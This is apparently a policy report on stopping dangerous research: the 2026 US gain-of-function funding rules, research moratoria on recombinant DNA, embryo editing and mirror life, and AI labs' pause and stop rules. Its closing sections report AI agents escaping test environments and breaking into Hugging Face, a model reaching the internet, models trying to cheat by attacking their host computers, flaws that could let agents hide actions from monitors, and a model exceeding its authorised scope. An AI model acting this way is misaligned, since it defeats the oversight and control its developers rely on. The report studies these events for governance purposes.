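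The policy does require the funding agency to look for dangerous projects that investigators have failed to identify. It also lets the review body audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the written statements that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. If the body audited the full 25% at random, an investigator who filed four false statements would have a 68% chance of at least one audit.

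However, 25% is a ceiling with no minimum, so the body could audit nothing and still comply. Auditing the full 25% would be a lot of work for a body whose main job is to review the dangerous proposals. NIH has typically made around 10,000 new research grants a year, which would mean some 2,500 audits for that agency alone. An audit of the paperwork would also miss any experiment that the investigator left out of the proposal.

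The penalties may improve compliance more than the audits do. An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the university's, and few research universities could easily survive five years without federal money for biology. Universities therefore have a strong incentive to supervise their staff, though the government may hesitate to impose a punishment that would also ruin hundreds of innocent scientists.

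Lying on the form could also lead to a lawsuit. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that institutions may face claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly obtains its money with a false statement. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician who knows that a professor lied has a financial reason to report it. Such reports could reveal dangerous projects better than random audits.

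The penalties could also frighten honest people. An investigator who fails to recognise unexpected dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research can face the same five-year exclusion as one who lies. Some may watch their results more carefully, while others may avoid whole subjects or tests that could give an unwelcome result.

### Too strict, too lax or too vague

Lipsitch, who wanted tighter control, isn't sure the 2026 policy provides it. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He was happier with the 2024 policy, which was narrower but more specific. The 2026 policy deliberately moves away from lists of pathogens. A list can miss a dangerous organism that nobody thought to include, but researchers can check whether theirs is on it.

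Gronvall is harsher. She told Science that she thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" to do with infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH pays for this research and has no reason to want less of it. Neither can prove what officials intended, but a vague rule with severe penalties can discourage useful work even if nobody meant it to.

The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but objects to the breadth of the ban, arguing that shutting down research in several of the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign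 collaboration*).

Wain-Hobson calls the society's complaint nonsense, because most of the seven categories resemble a list in the Fink report, an influential 2004 study of dual-use biology. This is a poor answer because the Fink report proposed that experts review such experiments before they began, and a category that is sensible for deciding what to review may be far too broad for deciding what to forbid. Segal's alternative is also incomplete, since better facilities reduce accidents but don't prevent others from misusing a published method.

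Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. The history since 2011 suggests one, because NIH funded the ferret work before any rule required a dual-use review, and the panel created in 2017 reviewed hardly any projects. She also asks who would choose the committee's members. That concern is harder to answer, because the funding agencies will choose them, and a future administration could fill the committee with people who approve everything or nothing.

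Some opponents of gain-of-function research think the policy is too weak. In *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, Fleetwood complains that the "potential" category lets agencies fund research with the same seven outcomes that the policy claims to ban. This overstates the loophole, since the review is supposed to confirm that a project is *not* DGOF research, and the researchers may have to change their experiments first. But he has found a real weakness, because the review body could let through many experiments with a modest chance of producing something terrible if it interprets "substantial risk" to mean a probable outcome.

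### A pause that continues until the rules are ready

Under the policy, the review body is due by 18 October 2026. The list of countries and organisations of concern and the guidance to universities are due by 17 November. (One passage gives agencies 180 days for their guidance and another gives 120, but NIH is using the shorter period.) Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint the responsible official. No agency appears to have announced the body, the list or the guidance. The long delay after the 2025 order is a reason to expect a missed deadline, but the lack of announcements doesn't prove there has been one.

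A delay would stop more research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the projects it has already flagged will stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. If an experiment might start a pandemic, it is sensible to keep it on hold while officials debate procedure. But nobody has yet judged these projects under the new procedure, and the harmless ones are losing time and staff along with the dangerous ones.

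### Private money and computer designs

Researchers can often avoid the ban by funding an experiment privately. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require new legislation. A working group is considering what to do about privately funded work.

Federal money gives the government some influence over privately funded projects at the same institution. An institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that others are funding, and report it each year. The policy strongly encourages the institution to prevent DGOF research but does not require it. A company that receives no federal money does not even have to report. Ignoring the policy may hurt its chances of getting federal funds or contracts later, but that deters only companies that want them.

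The horsepox experiment recreated a virus that may have died out in nature, which could easily fall under the seventh outcome. But because the work was privately funded, the funding ban would not have stopped it even if the laboratory had been in the United States. An American university with federal grants would at most have had to report it.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes a stronger laboratory safety policy, which would apply to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, no matter who funds the particular project. The existing guidelines, which it would replace, began almost 50 years ago and cover only engineered genetic material. The new policy would add natural pathogens that cause disease in people, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). NIH is accepting comments until 19 October 2026,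 and the rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version.

The draft is mainly about doing research safely, not about whether the research is worth doing, so it would not by itself stop a well-contained but reckless experiment. It could still help people judge other projects, because institutions would have to report confirmed and potential laboratory infections, and every incident at the two highest levels of containment (NIH 2026). Several years of honest reports from every NIH-funded institution might settle some of the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

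The July policy mostly does not restrict design work done on a computer. A federal grant can pay for software that designs new biological agents, or for the designs themselves, unless the project involves a country or organisation of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology, but monitoring does not include the power to refuse funding.

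There is a good reason for this exemption, since much of the same software helps to design medicines, and a computer file cannot infect anyone. But one group could design a dangerous virus with federal money and publish the result, and a privately funded group could then build it, without the ban applying to either. The last check might be the company that receives the DNA order. Elsewhere, the policy treats dangerous information as something that can seriously harm society, so it is odd to exempt the research most likely to produce only information.

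### Laboratories abroad

The United States can attach conditions to the money it sends abroad, but enforcing them is difficult. After the Covid pandemic began, the Wuhan Institute of Virology refused to cooperate with its American research partner, and investigators could not retrieve records of work that NIH had helped fund. The 2026 policy therefore forbids federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for research by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. If research in another country could pose a threat, the agency must check that the laboratory meets American safety standards before funding it.

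Withholding the money also gives up the influence that came with it. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that NIH supported an average of 2,040 projects with foreign components each year from 2022 to 2024, and 38% fewer in 2025 and 2026. Most were probably harmless, and some involved clinical trials on rare diseases. A foreign laboratory that loses its American grant no longer has to follow American rules, and it can continue the dangerous work if its own government or a private donor will pay.

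Canada relies on licences instead. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, almost anyone who works with a human pathogen needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, regardless of who pays for the work, and working without one is a crime. The law therefore covers the private companies that the American policy misses. But the licence depends on whether the work poses an undue risk to public health or safety, and one licence can cover many experiments, so an experiment can go ahead without anyone asking whether its benefits justify its risk. The horsepox team worked in Canada after the licensing system took effect. The best system would probably combine the two approaches, requiring a licence from everyone and a separate review of the few experiments that could cause a catastrophe.

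## Moratoria that researchers impose on themselves

A moratorium is an agreed halt to research. Researchers can agree to one within weeks, as the bird-flu researchers did in January 2012, even if no law covers their work. Governments can take years to write funding rules and licensing laws.

A self-imposed moratorium usually begins when a scientist notices a danger, often in her own work, and tells colleagues. A respected group then asks everyone in the field to stop a particular kind of experiment. Nobody has to obey, so the request works much better if funders refuse to pay for the experiments and journals refuse to publish them. The group also needs to explain what would end the halt, such as a conference or evidence that the work is safe. Otherwise, people who opposed the halt from the start will decide for themselves when it is over.

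### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living E. coli. According to AI Impacts, other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and persuaded him to stop.

A year later, researchers in California showed that bacteria would copy recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), so many more laboratories could soon do similar work. In 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" some of these experiments until an international conference could discuss them. Sundaram (2023) writes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists complied. They did so even though the technique had not harmed anyone and its inventors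 thought direct harm unlikely.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. After three days, the participants agreed that most of the research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They continued to defer the most dangerous work, such as experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on their recommendations and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

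The halt therefore relied on goodwill alone for less than two years, and scientists had good reason to expect it to end soon for most experiments. Each of them lost little by waiting because their rivals were waiting too. The danger also turned out to be small, and NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful when they had no data. He was probably right, but Asilomar doesn't show whether scientists would permanently give up a valuable technique that proved dangerous.

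The meeting's critics have a stronger complaint about who attended. Sundaram counts some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The historian Charles Weiner objected that the participants treated the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to make weapons using genetic engineering. Asilomar could hardly have stopped it, but the participants did not discuss how to deal with people who wanted to make a dangerous organism.

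Self-interest may also have helped the scientists agree. Sundaram asks whether they were trying to avoid stricter rules from outside. The historian Luis Campos says the meeting began to produce guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

### Gene-edited babies

Scientists tried a similar moratorium on heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. The attempt shows how a voluntary halt can fail, although heritable genome editing is not an existential risk.

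In 2015, several groups of scientists published warnings about editing human embryos. That December, an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese academies declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The summit had no power to punish anyone, and it did not specify who would decide when society had agreed.

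In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had ways to prevent a father from passing it on, so the medical benefit was small. Zadeh writes in *The Doomsday Organism* that He nonetheless expected the work to win him a Nobel Prize.

He Jiankui had discussed his plans with several researchers at Stanford, and months before the announcement he told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, about a pregnancy. Mello and some of the others objected, but He continued. Stanford later cleared its researchers of wrongdoing and said that they had urged He to follow proper procedures. None of these scientists warned the public, and it was not clear which authority they should have told.

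Chinese health regulations had forbidden this use of embryos since 2003, but they set no specific criminal penalty. In 2019 a court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. This law is a much stronger deterrent than a summit's statement, although it does not bind a scientist who moves to a country without one.

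### Why biologists turned against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use the same form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, but until recently several leading biologists wanted to.

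Ornes reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to look for exciting ideas that the US National Science Foundation should fund. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, recalls that "everybody" thought mirror bacteria were a cool idea. The bacteria might teach biologists about the origin of life and manufacture long-lasting drugs. The foundation awarded about $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, and public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

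No immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the Virginia meeting, according to Glass. Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that ordinary life could not attack a mirror organism, but building one seemed so remote then that nobody investigated further.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT began studying the danger of mirror cells after 2019, with money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. By early 2024 the group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

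Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of an immune response. The cells that first detect a pathogen use receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed, so they might never trigger the rest of the response.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, Glass, Esvelt, Relman and Hand, published their warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue as follows:

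1. A mirror bacterium could find food. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and ordinary E. coli can grow on these alone.
2. Immune systems would struggle to fight it. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that helps immune cells recognise an invader, and don't reliably trigger antibodies.
3. It could infect many species. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a mirror bacterium could do the same and then multiply unchecked.
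4. It could spread through the environment. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
5. People could not get rid of it. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal on Earth.

An ordinary disease usually infects a limited range of hosts, and people who survive it often become immune. A mirror bacterium might kill people, livestock and crops at the same time and then remain in the soil to infect the survivors. The scientists say only that they can't rule this out.

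They also reject building a mirror bacterium with safeguards. A laboratory could make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and another laboratory could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

The benefits of creating a living mirror cell are small because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. The risk is therefore unusually easy to weigh against the benefits, since even a small chance of killing everyone outweighs products that people could get in other ways.

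A consensus formed so early partly because the scientists thought mirror life was at least a decade away, so nobody had a product to withdraw, and the few people trying to build it could move on to related work. Adamala said "We're not going to do it," as quoted by ZME Science, and stopped her own research on mirror cells.

### Turning the warning into a rule

In February 2025, at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, according to Zadeh. Scientists discussed the issue further in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and private funders including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said they would not pay for work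 leading to a mirror microbe.

Public funders have been slower. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the main British funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said on 31 July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. By then this was no longer quite true of the United States, whose new ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research names mirror organisms but does not cover private money.

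Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, thinks a halt needs "something with teeth". She told Zadeh that funders and publishers should enforce it, because a scientist can't have a career without money and papers. She suspects that some researchers kept working during the American pause on gain-of-function research, since they published a number of papers as soon as it ended. This is weak evidence, because NIH had exempted some projects, but it is a reason to check whether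 researchers have stopped.

A rule against deliberately making a mirror bacterium is easy to write, but deciding which earlier steps to forbid is difficult, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established mechanism for doing so. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They recommend no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules that is not aimed at building a mirror bacterium, and they want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

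The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, so a mirror version could produce mirror drugs much more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop short of making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Fady could accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put them into a living organism or synthetic cell. But safety would then depend on every laboratory with mirror ribosomes keeping to that agreement, and the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that one would eventually break it.

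### The scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Zhu (2025) writes that such an organism would need hundreds to thousands of different components, and that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. His planned ribosome could make only short proteins of up to about 300 amino acids.

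Zhu proposes that governments wait to pass restrictions until someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Nobody has done this yet, and he expects a mirror cell to be much harder, so governments could learn more in the meantime. Another advantage is that the rules would be tied to something people can observe.

However, researchers could reach the checkpoint before governments are ready. In July 2026 researchers announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that can feed, grow and replicate, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). The magazine describes it as a step towards a true synthetic cell, so it may not meet Zhu's test. But the US government took nearly fifteen months to replace a single funding policy, and an international agreement would probably take longer. It would be safer for governments to agree on the restrictions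 now and use the checkpoint to decide when some of them should begin.

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", since ordinary bacteria can eat far more of what is available. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling that also suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Competition is a serious objection to the idea that mirror bacteria would take over soils and oceans, but it is less reassuring about infections, because healthy blood contains few bacteria for an invader to compete with.

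Other critics point to glycans, the complex sugars on the surface of cells. Natural glycans vary in handedness, even in pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both forms. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do alone. If so, the second step of the argument would be much weaker. Researchers can investigate this by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that can reproduce. Fady's centre has listed such questions and is offering grants to study them.

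Ellington also worries about what a ban would prevent, and asks whether people should have stopped the transistor because social media would later harm young people. This is a good argument against banning all of mirror biology, but most supporters of a halt do not propose that. It applies better to a ban on work on the mirror ribosome, which might produce useful drugs and would raise the risk only indirectly.

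Both camps have interests at stake. Zhu could lose a decade's work, and Coefficient Giving, which helps fund the campaign against mirror life, has long made preventing engineered pandemics a priority. Adamala and Glass argued against their own research, which is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be wrong. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the question, and scientists met again in Singapore this autumn.

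### Open letters on AI

AI researchers have also called for halts, with much less success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

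No such pause followed. Musk launched his own AI company within months, and in December Google announced what it called its "largest and most capable" model.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 others. The idea appealed to people with very different politics, but almost none of the signatories ran a company that could build superintelligence. A year later, no major AI power has adopted the ban.

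Like the proposal on mirror life, this one would forbid something that doesn't yet exist unless researchers first show it is safe. The main difference is that a company can sell mirror molecules without ever making a mirror bacterium, while an AI company earns money from each more capable model, and nobody knows which model would be the last safe one.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that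 can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

These people have far more power to slow AI than most of the earlier signatories did. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

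But the employees also asked for much less. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and named no model or date at which anyone should stop, so a company could support the letter and continue training. Axios's headline calls the companies' race a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, but that did not oblige any competitor to do the same.

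### What makes a halt last

A small community helps a moratorium hold, because its members know one another and can see who is still working. But small size isn't enough by itself. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they have not stopped together. The few people He Jiankui confided in about his project did not prevent it.

How much researchers have to give up probably matters more. Mirror life has few potential benefits that chemists can't provide, so researchers would give up almost nothing by halting it for good. Recombinant DNA was far more valuable, and by 1982 patients could get insulin made by engineered bacteria. Its moratorium probably held because it was short, and because NIH then funded the research on condition that scientists followed the rules. If the scientists at Asilomar had tried to ban the technique permanently, some of them would very likely have defied the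 ban.

A moratorium also needs someone who can punish researchers who break it. NIH could withhold money from a biologist, and China can now imprison anyone who repeats He Jiankui's experiment. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, who reward them for getting ahead, so a funders' boycott is unlikely to work. Governments would have to threaten the companies with penalties instead.

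The biologists also had the advantage of acting early, because they warned about mirror life while the work was still unprofitable. AI companies could likewise act early on narrower projects they do not yet depend on, such as letting a model train its successor without human supervision. They would have to agree soon, because their own employees say the companies may be close to automating AI research.

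## Stop rules and legal powers over frontier AI development

An American company does not need anyone's permission to train a more capable AI model. Its managers decide whether to train it, usually under a safety policy that the company wrote and can change. Governments have begun to regulate frontier models, but mostly by requiring companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

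A check just before release may come too late. Developers usually train a frontier model first to predict huge amounts of text and other data (pretraining), then reward it for doing tasks well (reinforcement learning, or RL). Many of these tasks involve running code, so a model can attack other computers before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own security test.

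### How a company's stop rule works

A typical company policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company tests its models for these capabilities, and if a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and senior management makes the final decision.

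OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It doesn't specify what probability of harm would meet that standard, so two careful managers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models the company promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and stronger protection against theft. Another threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and looks likely to speed it up further.

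Anthropic admits that this last threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress had not risen.

An outside estimate has since come close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic could fairly reply that its threshold covers capabilities in general and uses the pace before AI contributed much as its baseline. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached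 the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. They can publish their criticisms but cannot refuse permission.

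### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came much closer to a real stop rule. It said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

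Anthropic explains that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not weaken any of its existing safeguards, but turned the more demanding ones it had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

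The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe and its own protections are worse. WPXI reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first commitment will seldom apply. The second requires detailed knowledge of what rivals do in private. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

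Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. The employee who led the policy's rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

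Anthropic is right that a lone company may remove little risk by stopping. But a stop rule is most useful when the company would rather continue, and a rule that lapses as soon as a rival catches up will not hold in a close race. Every other company can make the same argument, and then nobody stops. To limit this, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to approve the Risk Report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that rivals are dangerous anyway. In April 2026 it also allowed the trust to request an outside review. The board and trust members are more independent than the chief executive, but they still belong to the company whose model they are judging.

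### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

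OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company came to declare Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

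In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Crossing the threshold led to delays and extra precautions, but OpenAI did not decide against releasing the model. The company restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and accepted that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt harmless work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

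The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, somebody who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting forbidden help at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including filters and bans, so the chance of a successful attack is lower.

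OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that training changed the behaviour OpenAI was testing for, but weaker evidence about how the models behave in situations nobody thought to test. The evidence so far in this report about both companies' models suggests that such situations arise quite often.

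### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work. In every case the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
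| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer pauses. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also began monitoring far more of its training, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within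 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

This did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI moved its frontier training to an environment without live internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October (OpenAI's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*). The company has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

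Outsiders had only a small part in the decision to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training restarted, the nonprofits had not verified the repairs.

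OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to the Wall Street Journal. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a test result before the public was harmed, although shelving a release does not stop employees from using a model internally.

The episodes show that companies can stop expensive work quickly if they want to. The companies lost money and time by stopping, and OpenAI stopped without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care. But OpenAI stopped training mainly in response to escapes that had already happened. A company that pauses only after an accident is relying on people surviving the first serious one.

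Anthropic's delay is more promising in this respect, because the company says no incident caused it. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although they had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and their price was volatile. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that it had released two new frontier models earlier that month.

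### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the documented arguments that operators in nuclear power and other dangerous industries use to show that a system is safe enough.

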